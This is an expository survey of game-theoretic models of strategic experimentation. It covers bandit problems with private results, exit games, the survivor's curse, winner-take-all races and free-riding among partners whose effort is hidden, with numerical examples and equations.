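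In the third arrangement, a player must pay to show its results to the other, and neither player does. Paying could be worthwhile only if it led the other player to experiment more and share what it found, and the model has no such encouragement effect. This result exposes a weakness in Heidhues and colleagues' argument about honest reporting, because players who are indifferent about reporting stop reporting as soon as it costs them anything. Writing up a failed study for others to read is more like this arrangement than the other two.

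Marlats and Ménager find that higher communication costs increase the total amount of experimentation, which they describe as more efficient because it reduces free-riding. But they also find that players' expected payoffs fall as the cost rises. In the numerical example above, two companies that never shared results would run 16 tests on a bad option, compared with eight or nine under public results. Each would learn only from its own eight tests and would abandon a good option as often as a lone company does. For some priors, though, players recognise a bad option sooner with an intermediate cost than with either free communication or none, because free communication leads them to slow down and wait for each other.

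Marlats and Ménager's later paper, *Strategic observation with exponential bandits* (2021), lets players choose when to start paying to observe each other, but players who stop observing cannot resume. The equilibria it constructs resemble the delayed plan in that players experiment at full intensity before they begin to observe each other and only partially afterwards.

### What rivalry changes

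Honest reporting depends on companies being indifferent to whether their rivals continue, and payoff rivalry removes that indifference. A company that has proved a compound worthless gains nothing by letting its rival keep testing it in Heidhues and colleagues' model, but does gain in Akcigit and Liu's. A company with a success may also prefer to hide it if announcing it would bring a competitor into its market.

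Rivalry also makes false announcements useful. Without rivalry, a company that lies loses because it can no longer learn from the other company's tests. A competitor may accept that loss if the lie keeps its rival working on a worthless compound. The threat to stop sharing information, which supports the first construction, is therefore weaker between rivals.

Rivals would therefore have good reason to disbelieve each other's unsupported claims. They could still learn from each other's choices, which are harder to fake because a company that wants to look successful has to pay for another test.

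## Rivals who watch each other's choices in silence

Two companies testing the same compound may each know that the other has begun a new study, but not how the other's last one turned out. If they never speak, each must judge the compound from its own results and from whether its rival carries on. Renault and colleagues analysed this case in a preprint of December 2025, which they revised in May 2026 for *Theoretical Economics*. They cite a 2017 survey in which Hörner and Skrzypacz described the problem as largely unsolved.

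The model is the same as the benchmark except that each player sees only the other's choices, not the results of the other's experiments. The players cannot send messages, and there is no payoff rivalry.

### What another experiment reveals

A player who has had a success keeps using the risky option, so a player who takes the safe option reveals that all their experiments have failed. Continuing with the risky option is harder to interpret, because a player whose experiments have all failed may also want to continue.

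Suppose a rival believes with probability 0.25 that an option is good, and that a good option succeeds one time in five. A player experiments with the option once, then again. If players who fail always stop, the second experiment proves that the first succeeded, and the rival's belief jumps to 1. If one in ten players who fail would continue, the belief rises to 0.48, and if half would, to 0.29. If all of them would continue, the rival learns nothing from the second experiment.

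A player who has failed can therefore hide the failure by experimenting again. A rival who thinks the first experiment may have succeeded will experiment for longer, and the player can learn how the rival's experiments went, without running those experiments itself, by watching whether the rival continues. The prospect of learning this way gives the player more reason to experiment now. Renault and colleagues describe a new form of the encouragement effect, in which players encourage each other by hiding bad news. The effect is missing from the benchmark with public results.

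### The encouragement cut-off

How pessimistic can a player be and still find this worthwhile? Renault and colleagues consider the simplest case. A player expects that one more experiment will lead its rival to run one too, and that both will then stop unless one of them succeeds. If the player takes the safe option instead, the rival stops at once. The player is indifferent at the belief p̂ for which

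(1−δ)(p̂λm − c) + δp̂λg + δ²p̂(1−λ)λg = 0

The first two terms are the same as in the condition for a lone player's cut-off p∗. The third is the value of the rival's experiment if the player's own fails. It carries an extra δ because the player learns of the rival's success one period late, when the rival uses the risky option again. Solving for p̂ gives the encouragement cut-off:

p̂ = c(1−δ) / (c(1−δ) + g(1−δ + λδ(1+δ−λδ)))

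In the running example (λ = 0.2, m = 10, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and a starting belief of 0.5), p̂ is about 0.196, between the lone player's cut-off of 0.26 and the planner's of 0.18. The next table shows what one more experiment is worth to a player who knows that every experiment so far has failed.

| Failures so far | Belief | Immediate expected loss | Later gain from the player's own experiment | Later gain from the rival's extra experiment |
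|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

After five or six failures, the experiment is worth its cost only if it prompts the rival to run another. After seven, it isn't worth its cost even if the rival does so.

The rival's hidden results can also discourage a player. If the rival has just run n experiments and is about to reveal by its next choice whether any succeeded, the player has less reason to run one of its own. Its own result will not matter if the rival has already succeeded. In that position the player needs a belief of at least

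p∗ₙ = c(1−δ) / (c(1−δ) + g(1−δ + δλ(1−λ)ⁿ))

In the example, this belief is 0.29 when the rival has one undisclosed result and 0.39 when it has five. It approaches 0.5, the belief at which an experiment just breaks even immediately.

### Never fewer experiments than in public

Renault and colleagues' most general result covers every Nash equilibrium, including those in which players randomise. If the option is bad, the players run at least as many experiments as they would with public results, and they eventually stop. In the running example, they run at least five experiments.

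The lower limit holds because hiding results never makes a player more pessimistic than seeing them all would. At worst, a player infers from its rival's choices that every experiment failed, which it would have known if results were public. As long as its belief stays above p∗ even in that case, a player would rather continue alone than let experimentation end.

In equilibrium, two players cannot keep each other experimenting forever, each taking the other's persistence as a sign of success and its own failures as bad luck. If a rival were certain to continue whatever its results, a player could learn nothing from the rival's choices. The player would then learn only from its own failures, and after enough of them it would stop.

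### Equilibria that rest on odd beliefs

Renault and colleagues first describe a simple Nash equilibrium in which each player runs as many experiments as it would alone, then reveals its results through its next choice. If either stops early, the other uses the risky option forever, so the one who stopped never learns the other's results. This threat can also support extra rounds of experiments, because a player will run several that look unprofitable in themselves in order to learn the rival's results.

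In the running example, the threat can support up to eight experiments by each player. The table compares this with the other arrangements. Each payoff is the sum of the two players' expected totals.

| Arrangement | Experiments on a bad option | Chance of abandoning a good option | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public results, players take turns without delay | 5 | 33% | 5.17 |
| Planner | 7 | 21% | 5.47 |
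| Private results, five experiments each | 10 | 11% | 5.21 |
| Private results, eight experiments each | 16 | 3% | 4.15 |

With eight experiments each, the players almost never abandon a good option, but they are much worse off than with public results. Their combined payoff is barely above the 3.97 they would earn if they could not observe each other at all. The preprint shows that, for other values, players in equilibria of this kind can run up to about 2.3 times as many experiments as the planner would choose, and any multiple of the number they would run with public results.

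The threat is not credible as it stands, because a player whose rival has just stopped has no reason to use the risky option forever unless it thinks the option is good. Renault and colleagues show that a similar plan can be a sequential equilibrium if players take a rival's stopping as proof that the rival has succeeded. The same odd belief supports Heidhues and colleagues' first construction. In the running example, this belief supports the equilibrium in which each player runs five experiments.

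Reasonable beliefs, as Renault and colleagues define them, rule this out. When a rival stops, a player must conclude that all the rival's experiments have failed. If the rival returns to the risky option on its next turn, the player learns nothing from this, because the rival has no hidden success to signal. These conditions allow only one set of beliefs for any pair of strategies.

### Between the planner's number and twice that number

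With reasonable beliefs, a player who has not had a success never experiments when their belief is below p̂, whether the equilibrium is pure or the players randomise. If it is pure and the starting belief is above p∗, the players also never stop for good until their shared failures would put the belief below p̂.

The players could not keep to a plan to stop sooner. Under such a plan, the player who ran the last experiment would be expected to stop if it failed, so running another would convince the rival that the last one had succeeded. The rival would then experiment too, and above p̂ that makes the extra experiment worth running.

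Renault and colleagues then compare p̂ with the planner's cut-off p∗∗, which is lower. Two failures are always enough to take a belief from p̂ to below p∗∗, so if the planner stops after N∗∗ failures, the players must run at least N∗∗ − 2 experiments on a bad option. They run at most 2N∗∗, because each player quits after at most N∗∗ failures of its own. This limit holds because, in a pure equilibrium, a rival's persistence either proves that the rival has had a success or leaves a player no more hopeful than its own failures justify.

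The upper bound is tight because, for suitable values, the players come arbitrarily close to twice the planner's number of experiments. For example, if a good option succeeds 10% of the time and pays 20, an experiment costs 1, the discount factor is 0.5 and the starting belief is 0.595, the formulas give five experiments with public results and six for the planner. With private results, in one pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs, each player experiments while its belief is at least p̂. Each runs five experiments before learning anything from the other, so ten fail if the option is bad. The players' combined payoff is about 2.5% lower than if they took turns with public results.

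This equilibrium needs rather special conditions. With the other values fixed, the plan produces exactly ten experiments only for starting beliefs between 0.590 and 0.597. Renault and colleagues note that very patient players cannot sustain such a plan unless a good option succeeds almost every time. The discount factor of 0.5, also used in their proof, makes the players very impatient.

### When no pure equilibrium exists

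The running example has no pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs. By the argument, any such equilibrium would have 7 to 14 failed experiments. The lower end is 7 rather than N∗∗ − 2 = 5 because it takes seven failures to bring the belief below 0.196.

The difficulty arises when a player has failed once and its belief lies between p̂ and p∗. If the rival expects the player to stop after a failure, a second experiment would look like proof of success and prompt the rival to join in, so the player would rather continue. But the player would rather stop if the rival expects it to continue regardless, because the rival then won't respond to a second experiment. Renault and colleagues show that with the example's costs and discount factor, no pure equilibrium exists for starting beliefs between about 0.234 and 0.291.

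Starting at 0.5, as the example does, does not avoid the problem. Suppose that five experiments have failed and both players then take the safe option. They now share a belief of 0.247 and are in the same position as two new players who start there. A pure equilibrium must specify what they would do next, even if they never expect to reach this point, and no pure plan works. The same problem arises for every starting belief above 0.234, because a single failure lowers the belief too little to skip the whole interval.

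The players must therefore randomise. In a simple case that Renault and colleagues solve, a player who has failed once continues with some probability, and its rival responds with some probability. They then run one, two or three experiments on a bad option, instead of the one they run when results are public. They sometimes stop while their belief is still above p̂, which cannot happen in a pure equilibrium.

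We can therefore say less about the running example than the range of 7 to 14 suggests. The players run at least five experiments on a bad option, and with some probability at least seven. The number is finite but may exceed 14. The claim that privacy removes significant under-experimentation applies only where pure equilibria exist, and Renault and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully describe the other equilibria.

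### When one player knows more at the start

Hidden information can encourage experimentation even when every result is public. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2018) extends the continuous-time model of Keller and colleagues by giving one player a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, about the risky option before play begins. One of Dong's examples is a specialist physician who knows more than a colleague about a new drug.

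In Dong's equilibrium, a specialist with an unfavourable signal may imitate one with a favourable signal by continuing to use the drug, but may give up at any moment. The longer the specialist persists, the more confident the colleague becomes that the signal was favourable. The colleague can therefore put in more effort over time, even though both have seen only failures. The colleague's effort has to grow for the imitation to continue, because the specialist is becoming more pessimistic and needs a larger reward to keep using the drug.

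In an earlier version, Dong (2016) shows that the imitation can last until the specialist's belief reaches the planner's cut-off. Zhou (2023), in *Strategic Experimentation with Two-sided Private Information*, describes Dong's result as a reduction in under-experimentation with no risk of over-experimentation. The two players in Dong's model see every failure, so they cannot accumulate hidden failures as Renault and colleagues' players do.

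Dong also finds that if the signal is precise enough, keeping it from one player raises the players' total payoff. A specialist with good news loses only slightly from the colleague's initial caution, because they are already optimistic and have little to learn from the colleague. The equilibrium requires a fairly precise signal and a substantial chance that it is unfavourable. Dong still listed the paper as a working paper in July 2026.

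The 2016 version compares these predictions with field studies of farmers in Mozambique and Ghana. In Mozambique, experienced farmers were more likely to adopt a new crop and responded less to other people's choices. In Ghana, novices responded more to news about a new fertiliser. Dong acknowledges that farmers who had better information and gave no thought to influencing their neighbours would behave the same way. The studies are therefore weak evidence for the encouragement effect.

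Zhou shows that players can experiment too much when both have private information. In his model each player knows only part of what the safe option will pay. A player who keeps using the risky option signals that its part is low, which encourages the other. If both parts are in fact high, the players may experiment beyond the point at which a fully informed planner would stop. On average they still do better than if they had shared the information at the start, because the encouragement reduces free-riding. It can therefore be worth accepting too much experimentation in some cases, though it is not in the running example with eight experiments each.

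### What the result depends on

The restriction to two players matters least. Renault and colleagues say that a version with more players would give similar results, with an upper bound of N∗∗ for each player. Separate turns matter more, because players who could switch between the options arbitrarily fast could use the switches as a code and in effect talk, as in the model of Heidhues and colleagues.

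The argument requires successes to be conclusive, so that a player who has succeeded never stops. If a success were only encouraging, a player might succeed once, fail several times and then give up. Stopping would no longer prove that every experiment had failed, and continuing would be a weaker sign of success.

The model also leaves out conclusive bad news, such as proof that a compound is toxic. Without rivalry, a company with such proof would stop, and a rival that could see it stop would get at least a hint of the danger.

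Payoff rivalry would change what each player wants its rival to believe. A competitor for a single patent might carry on to keep its rival on a dead end, or pretend to have failed when it had succeeded. The bounds on the number of experiments do not cover either case.

The planner's number includes only the two players' costs and gains. If each experiment also risks harming other people, the efficient number is lower, and even the five experiments that the players run in public could be too many.

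## Learning from a rival's permanent exit

The players in Renault and colleagues' model can pause, watch their rival, and come back to the risky option if the rival seems to have succeeded. A firm that has closed its laboratory and dismissed its research team may find it too expensive to return. A firm that quits permanently runs no more experiments and cannot use anything it later learns from its rival. It therefore quits only when its own results are poor, which makes its exit a credible sign of failure.

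Suppose a risky option is good with probability 0.5, and that a good option succeeds in 30% of experiments while a bad one never succeeds. After two failures, a firm's belief that the option is good falls to 0.33. If its rival has also run two experiments and would quit if both failed, the rival's exit reveals two more failures and lowers the firm's belief to 0.19. If the rival stays, it must have had a success, and the firm's belief rises to 1.

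A firm with two failures has only a 17% chance of seeing the rival stay, but it may be willing to pay for a third experiment to find out whether the rival does. A rival with two failures has the same reason to wait, so staying is only weak evidence of success. If such a rival quits half the time, its exit still lowers the firm's belief to 0.19, but its staying raises the belief only to 0.43.

### Who quits, and at what belief

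Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One‐Arm Bandit Problems*, study two players who have no payoff rivalry, see each other's choices but not each other's payoffs, and cannot return after stopping. They prove that in every equilibrium the players use cut-off strategies, each staying in a given round only if its own results have left it optimistic enough. The cut-off can differ from round to round because a rival's decision to stay may be more informative in some rounds than in others. A player who quits in a given round therefore always has worse results than it would have needed to stay, so in equilibrium no player quits in response to good results.

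*On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) compares private with public results in a related continuous-time model. Its example is two drug companies working on related molecules, and again neither loses if the other succeeds. When results are private, players in the symmetric equilibrium choose their quitting times at random, so waiting at any one moment would reveal little. The only sudden news a player can receive is that its rival has quit. That would not change the mind of a player who was about to quit anyway, so waiting for it has no value. Each player therefore quits at the same belief as a lone player would, but stays longer because the rival's continued presence is mildly encouraging and delays that belief.

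When results are public, a player who is about to quit would change their mind if they saw the rival succeed. Players therefore continue at beliefs below the cut-off at which a lone player would quit, provided that the other continues too. They do not do this in the benchmark of Keller and colleagues, where a player can switch to the safe option and return after someone else succeeds. When exit is permanent, a player can benefit from a rival's success only if they have not yet quit when it happens.

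Privacy therefore has the opposite effect on the cut-off from the one that Renault and colleagues found among players who can return.

### Exit waves in large groups

With two firms, one exit reveals everything the quitter knew. In a large group, the first exit leaves most of the information hidden, and Murto and Välimäki (2011) show in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* that the rest comes out in bursts. Their players do not compete for a prize. Each sees who has quit but not who has succeeded, and a player who succeeds never leaves.

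Suppose that many firms are testing the same option, which is good with probability 0.5. A good option takes a firm ten months on average to succeed. A lone firm would quit after 12 months without a success, when its belief that the option is good had fallen to 0.23. In a large group, almost all the unsuccessful firms are still there after month 12. Each further month without a success makes a firm more pessimistic, but seeing that the others have not quit makes it more optimistic. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so every unsuccessful firm's belief stays at about 0.23.

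When one firm eventually leaves, it reveals that it had no success, and the beliefs of the other unsuccessful firms drop below the cut-off. They would all like to leave, but if they were all about to do so at once, each would rather wait a moment, because the number of exits would show whether the option was good. Murto and Välimäki show that the firms resolve this by leaving at random. If any leave, the rest remain pessimistic and another round of exits may follow. The wave ends either with a round in which nobody leaves, which restores the belief to 0.23, or with a collapse, in which every firm without a success leaves. When firms can react quickly, the whole wave takes almost no time.

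In a very large group, a wave on a good option practically never ends in collapse. On a bad option, a wave that starts after t months ends in collapse with probability 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the monthly rate of success on a good option. At month 12, this probability is about 70%. In the other 30% of cases, the wave dies out and the firms continue as before, even though the option is worthless.

A firm that has neither succeeded nor seen a collapse must keep the same belief about whether the option is good. Successes occur only on good options and collapses only on bad ones, so its belief stays constant only if both occur at the same rate, which here is once every ten months on average. Firms therefore stay on a bad option for an average of ten months after a lone firm would have quit. A thousand firms that shared their results would know within days that the option was bad, but adding more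 firms does not shorten the delay if they only watch each other.

The benefit comes when the option is good. A lone firm would abandon a good option 30% of the time, but in a large group hardly any firm does. In this model, private results make firms stay too long on bad options and very rarely make them leave good ones too early.

Murto and Välimäki prove that the gain and the loss cancel exactly in the symmetric equilibrium, so a firm's expected payoff is the same as if it had no one to watch. This result requires identical firms. If costs differ, the firms with lower costs gain from watching the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning in a Model of Exit*, finds that almost all players in a large group make the right choice in the long run, yet earn much less than they would by sharing information.

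The long delay depends on bad news building up slowly. Murto and Välimäki point out that in the 2007 model of Rosenberg and colleagues, one result can be so bad that a player leaves immediately. With many players, the number who leave after the first round would then be enough to tell whether the option is good. Firms testing a compound that often proves toxic in the first study would be closer to this case.

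It is unclear whether large groups of competitors would behave the same way. Murto and Välimäki leave payoff rivalry to later work and expect that studying more than two competing firms would require quite different methods.

### The survivor's curse

Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, model rivalry, but only between two firms. The first to make an invention takes the whole prize. Neither firm knows how quickly the invention is likely to arrive, but each receives a private signal about it before the race. During the race, each firm sees only whether its rival has won or quit.

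A firm stays as long as the prize times its expected rate of winning exceeds the running cost. The chance that the rival will win first does not affect when the firm quits, because a firm that stays one more day and then quits without winning gets nothing afterward, whether or not the rival has won. Rivalry still matters because it prevents the firms from sharing their signals.

The firm must therefore guess its rival's signal. While the rival is still in the race, the firm knows only that the signal was good enough to keep it there. When the rival quits, the firm learns that the signal was exactly the worst one that would have kept the rival in until then. If the firm was close to quitting, it leaves at once and regrets having stayed so long. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. The opposite mistake is the quitter's curse, in which a firm leaves and then sees its rival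 carry on because the rival had a much better signal.

As a simple case of their formulas, suppose the unknown rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 a month, and the prize is worth ten months of one firm's costs. The private signal works like the time a pilot study took to succeed, so a shorter time is better news.

| | Pilots took 6 and 7 months | Pilots took 2 and 12 months |
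|---|---|---|
| Signals shared: both firms quit | Month 3.5 | Month 3.0 |
| Signals private: firm with the slower pilot quits | Month 5.0 | Month 1.8 |
| Signals private: firm with the faster pilot quits | Month 5.0 | Month 4.2 |

When the pilots took 6 and 7 months, each firm overestimates the other's signal, and both stay a month and a half too long. When the pilots took 2 and 12 months, the pessimistic firm leaves too early. The optimistic firm then continues alone until the two have done six months of work in total. They would have done the same amount if they had shared their signals, but some of it would have happened sooner.

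Whether secrecy leads to too much or too little research on average depends on how much the delay matters. In a working paper, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) argue that if a planner is impatient enough, the loss from postponed work outweighs the excess research caused by the survivor's curse, and they conclude that secrecy can slow innovation. In the published version, they claim only that the two curses push research in opposite directions.

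Moscarini and Squintani also propose a test for private information. If two firms with different costs know the same things, the less efficient one should almost always quit first. If they quit together, each was probably relying on the other's presence. As a possible example, they cite the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, which teams in Japan, the United States and Europe all abandoned in the early 1990s. But they note that the few machines the teams built were commercial failures. Everyone could see those failures, so the teams might have stopped at the same time even if they had no secrets from each other. The model doesn't include such public setbacks, so the test works only if we can rule them out.

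### Why the better-informed firm can lose

The two firms in a race may also differ in how much they know. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, study a winner-take-all race between an established firm and a startup that have the same costs and ability. Each firm privately receives a good or bad signal about whether an invention is feasible, and the established firm's signal is more accurate. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more.

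Suppose the invention is feasible with probability 0.5 and each firm quits when its belief that the invention is feasible falls to 0.25. The established firm's signal is right 80% of the time and the startup's 70%. If the invention is feasible, a firm takes a year on average to produce it.

A bad signal lowers the established firm's belief to 0.20, so the firm never enters. The startup infers from this that the signal was bad. If the startup's own signal was also bad, its belief is 0.10 and it gives up. If its own signal was good, its belief is 0.37, and it works alone for up to 6.7 months as the only firm that can win. When the established firm's signal is good, both firms enter and eventually leave at the same time, so they have equal chances of winning.

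Overall, the startup wins 21% of the time and the established firm 18%. If each worked alone, the established firm would succeed more often, 37% of the time compared with 33% for the startup.

The established firm could in principle learn from the startup, but it would take too long. A startup that sees the established firm enter assumes that the established firm's signal was good, and then stays for at least 9.8 months even if its own signal was bad. An established firm with a bad signal would have to fund the project for that long to learn what the startup knows. Even if the startup's signal was good, the project would become unprofitable after 3.4 months without success by either firm.

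An established firm that stays out because of a bad signal soon sees whether the startup continues. If it does, its signal must have been good, and the established firm's belief rises to 0.37. The established firm would now like to join the race but cannot. In these cases private information makes the better-informed firm leave too early. Awaya and Krishna nevertheless say that firms in their model invest more in total than a planner would choose.

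Awaya and Krishna show that each firm's expected profit rises with the accuracy of its own signal. The established firm does worse only relative to the startup, which can learn from its choices. The startup's advantage is the only equilibrium outcome if its signal is much less accurate than the established firm's. That advantage disappears if the startup's signal is worthless or the established firm's is perfect.

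Awaya and Krishna use the hard-disk industry to motivate their model. Of the 17 firms in it in 1976, only IBM's disk-drive division survived until 1995. But they cite Igami (2017), who attributed about 60% of the turnover between two generations of drives to established firms having less to gain from a new product that would replace one they already sold. Awaya and Krishna leave this motive out of their model to isolate the effect of information, so the industry's history does not show how large that effect is.

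The startup's advantage also depends on being able to see the established firm leave. When Awaya and Krishna make exits unobservable, as Akcigit and Liu do with moves between lines of research, the better-informed firm earns more. They consider visible exits realistic because drug companies must register their trials and report progress, and firms in other industries must tell investors about their research.

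## Partners whose effort cannot be seen

In the models so far, the parties hide their results, but in a joint project the results may be the only thing everyone can see. Suppose two laboratories are looking for a vaccine together and have agreed to split the credit and the income. If either succeeds, both learn of it at once and both gain, but neither can tell how many hours the other works. Bonatti and Hörner study this case in *Collaborating*. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, compare it to co-authors in different places who share an online folder, where a solution would appear as soon as one of them found it.

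The project is good or bad, and no partner knows which. Each of the n partners decides at every moment what fraction u of full time to spend on it. Full-time work costs c a month. On a good project, a partner working full time succeeds at an average rate of λ a month, and a bad project never succeeds. The first success ends the project and is worth v to every partner, whoever achieves it. Partners cannot see each other's effort, so they judge the project by how long it has gone without success and how hard they think the others have worked.

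### Why each partner waits

A partner could always leave some of today's work until tomorrow. If p is the belief that the project is good and r is the monthly discount rate, waiting postpones an expected net gain of pλv − c, which costs r(pλv − c). But the other partners might succeed in the meantime, and the work would then be unnecessary. That happens at rate λp(n−1)u and saves c. In the symmetric equilibrium, the two sides balance:

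r(pλv − c) = cλp(n−1)u

If the others worked harder than this, a partner would rather wait for them. If they worked less, the partner would rather get on with it. Write b for λv/c, the monthly return on full-time work on a good project as a multiple of its cost. Effort is then

u = r(b − 1/p) / (λ(n−1))

Combining this with Bayes' rule gives each partner's effort after t months without success, from a starting belief of p₀:

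u(t) = (r(b−1) / (λ(n−1))) / (1 + ((1−p₀)/(bp₀−1))·e^(gt)), where g = nr(b−1)/(n−1)

The formula holds as long as it gives no more than full-time work. Otherwise the partners begin with a spell of full-time work.

Suppose that p₀ is 0.5, full-time work on a good project takes ten months on average to succeed (λ = 0.1), a month's work costs 1, success is worth 40 to each partner, and r is 0.01.

| Months without success | Two partners: effort of each | Two partners: belief | Four partners: effort of each | Four partners: belief |
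|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.50 | 6.7% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 14.8% | 0.40 | 5.5% | 0.43 |
| 24 | 9.6% | 0.33 | 4.3% | 0.37 |
| 36 | 5.6% | 0.29 | 3.2% | 0.33 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 0.26 | 1.5% | 0.28 |

Four partners together start by putting in 27% of one person's time, while two together start with 40%. If the project is good, two partners have a 51% chance of success within two years, and four have a 41% chance. The larger team takes one and a half times as long to reach any given belief about the project. Bonatti and Hörner show more generally that the expected delay before a success, if there is one, grows with the number of partners.

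Effort is this low because the partners are patient. At a discount rate of 1% a month, they lose little by waiting. At 2%, they would start out working twice as hard.

The partners never stop working entirely. As the belief falls towards c/(λv), or 0.25 here, the gain from working shrinks towards zero. The partners' effort shrinks with it, so the belief never reaches that value. Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, find the same persistence when the partners choose their effort period by period. They warn against taking this result literally, because real projects have fixed costs such as wages and office space, and organisations close them after enough failures.

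### Too little work, and too late

A partner working alone would also stop at a belief of 0.25, but would reach it after 11 months of full-time work. As in the benchmark with public results, two partners do no more work in total than one would. They spread the same 11 months of work over an indefinite future.

A planner would count the gain to both partners and keep them working until the belief reached 0.125. That takes 19.5 months of work, which two people can finish in under ten months. By comparison, the partners do too little work in total, because each ignores what a success is worth to the other, and they do it too late, because each hopes the other will make it unnecessary.

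Unlike Akcigit and Liu's firms, the partners do not duplicate dead ends. Every partner learns of a success immediately and, in equilibrium, is right about how hard the others have worked, so nobody holds evidence that would lead the others to stop.

### What a secret slacker believes

When a partner secretly does less than expected, the others think more attempts have failed than really have. The slacker knows the true number and is therefore more optimistic about the project than they are.

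If one of the two partners in the example did nothing for the first year, the other's belief would fall to 0.40 as planned, but the slacker's would fall only to 0.45. At that belief the slacker gains more by working now than by waiting, since the other partner's effort has not changed. The slacker's best plan is to work full time for about two and a half months, until he has made up the missing work, and then rejoin the original path. Secret slacking therefore only postpones the work, and in equilibrium a partner gains nothing by postponing it.

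### Why watching can make things worse

Hörner and Skrzypacz explain why partners can work less hard when they see each other's effort. If the others see one partner slack, they realise that the project has had fewer attempts than planned, so they stay more hopeful and later work harder than they otherwise would. Slacking therefore saves a partner effort now and brings more help later.

In the example, if effort is visible and depends only on the partners' shared belief, each partner starts at 4.5% of full time instead of 20%.

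| Arrangement | Total work on a bad project | Chance of missing a good project | Expected payoff to each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner alone | 11.0 months | 33% | 4.36 |
| Two partners, effort visible | 11.0 months | 33% | 4.51 |
| Two partners, effort hidden | 11.0 months | 33% | 7.75 |
| Two partners, effort hidden, best deadline for full-time work | 8.7 months | 42% | 7.86 |
| Planner directing two partners | 19.5 months | 14% | 9.87 |

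When partners can see each other's effort, having a partner is worth hardly more than working alone. But this calculation leaves out threats. Partners who can see each other could agree to stop working if anyone slacked, as the players do in Hörner and colleagues' model. *Collaborating* claims only that better monitoring need not help. In the laboratory, Brütt's pairs put in more effort when they could see each other, which is also evidence against the prediction.

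The argument also depends on the kind of news a project produces. In Bonatti and Hörner (2017), *Learning to disagree in a game of experimentation*, the news is a public breakdown that proves the option bad, such as a serious side effect. Each month of testing without a breakdown makes the partners more confident. Visible slacking discourages the others here, because a month without a breakdown is weaker evidence if nobody was testing. They respond by working less, which punishes the slacker. Visible effort raises welfare in this case. When effort is hidden, the partners choose at random when to start using the risky option, so they form different beliefs and coordinate badly.

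Projects where everyone waits for a first success are therefore a poor guide to projects where everyone watches for a first accident.

### Deadlines

A deadline discourages postponement because it limits how much work a partner can leave for later. In the example, the longest deadline at which both partners work full time from the start is 4.36 months. With this deadline, they do less work in total and miss a good project more often than they would without one, but they learn much faster.

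The deadline raises their payoff only from 7.75 to 7.86, which closes a small part of the gap between their payoff and the planner's. The timing matters, because a four-month deadline would give them 7.51, less than they get with no deadline. The deadline must also be firm. Their belief is still 0.29 when it arrives, so both would like to continue, and they would have less reason to hurry if they expected an extension.

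### Partners who hide a success

In *Delay and Deadlines*, Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) study partners who can hide their successes as well as their effort. For example, two founders might be raising money separately for the same venture. Each can prove how much they have raised or keep quiet about it. The project is certain to be feasible, so the founders learn nothing about its quality. A second success adds value, though less than the first, and both founders lose something with each month of delay.

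After the first success is announced, neither founder wants to work toward another. A founder who succeeds therefore has a reason to hide it, because the other may keep trying and bring in more money. These partners hide successes to keep each other doing work that has some value, unlike Akcigit and Liu's firms, which hide failures to keep a rival doing worthless work.

Suppose that full-time work again takes ten months on average to succeed and costs 1 a month. The first success is worth 16 to each founder and the second 8, and each month of delay lowers each founder's payoff by 0.15. With a five-year deadline, the formulas of Campbell and colleagues give two phases. For the first 20 months, each founder works at 15% of full time and announces a success at once, because the other founder is working too little to be likely to add a second success soon enough to justify the delay. During the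 last 40 months, a founder who succeeds stops working and stays silent until the deadline.

An unsuccessful founder works harder in this second phase, but only up to a point. As time passes, the other founder is more likely to have already succeeded, in which case a further success would be worth only 8. Once the chance that the other has nothing falls to 25%, more work is no longer worthwhile. Each unsuccessful founder therefore does only 13.9 months of full-time work over the 40-month phase. Campbell and colleagues relate this to Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available.

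The best deadline is 13.9 months, which gives the founders just enough time for that work. Each can then expect 9.9, compared with 6.0 if the deadline is five years. If all successes were public, each could expect at most 6.0, whatever the deadline. Privacy helps because a founder who succeeds can hope for the other's success as well, which makes succeeding more attractive. A planner would achieve 12.5.

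The advantage of privacy depends on choosing the deadline well. If the deadline is so short that both founders would work full time anyway, and a second success is not worth the effort, they do better when successes are public. Adding partners shortens the period for which full effort is possible, because each partner thinks it more likely that someone else has already succeeded.

Campbell and colleagues point to studies of executive teams in the microcomputer industry in the 1980s, which linked fast decisions under strict deadlines to better company performance. This link fits the model, but better-run companies might also decide faster, and the comparison does not show whether anyone was hiding a success.

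### When the amount of work is unknown

In *Collaborating*, every failure makes further work look less promising. But if a project is known to require a lot of work, each month without success may bring it closer to completion. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, covers both cases by assuming that a project succeeds once the partners' combined effort reaches an unknown total, about which they can have any beliefs. As before, success is public, effort is hidden, and there is a deadline.

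Partners' willingness to work depends on how the chance of success from one more unit of effort changes as past effort accumulates. If the chance rises, work done now makes everyone's later work more productive, which encourages the others and partly offsets free-riding. If it falls, work done now discourages the others, which gives partners another reason to hold back. The chance falls in the project Bonatti and Hörner model, because the project may fail no matter how much effort goes into it.

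Külpmann also finds a last-minute rush that is absent from *Collaborating*. He assumes that each extra hour of work in a day is more tiring than the one before, so partners with little time left have to crowd the remaining work together. In one case of his equation, each unit of effort has the same chance of success (a hazard rate of 1), the disutility of effort a is a²/2 per unit of time, the deadline is 2 and nobody discounts the future. Two partners then work four times as hard at the deadline as at the start, and four partners work eight times as hard. A burst of work just before a deadline doesn't prove that the partners have been free-riding, because a planner would also have them speed up at the end, though from a higher starting level.

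With two or more partners, the work done by any date never exceeds what a planner would want, whatever the partners believe about the total required. These models therefore predict too little experimentation rather than duplication. The main exception is when partners conceal their successes. Campbell and colleagues show that they can then produce more successes than is efficient, because some keep working after the project has enough.

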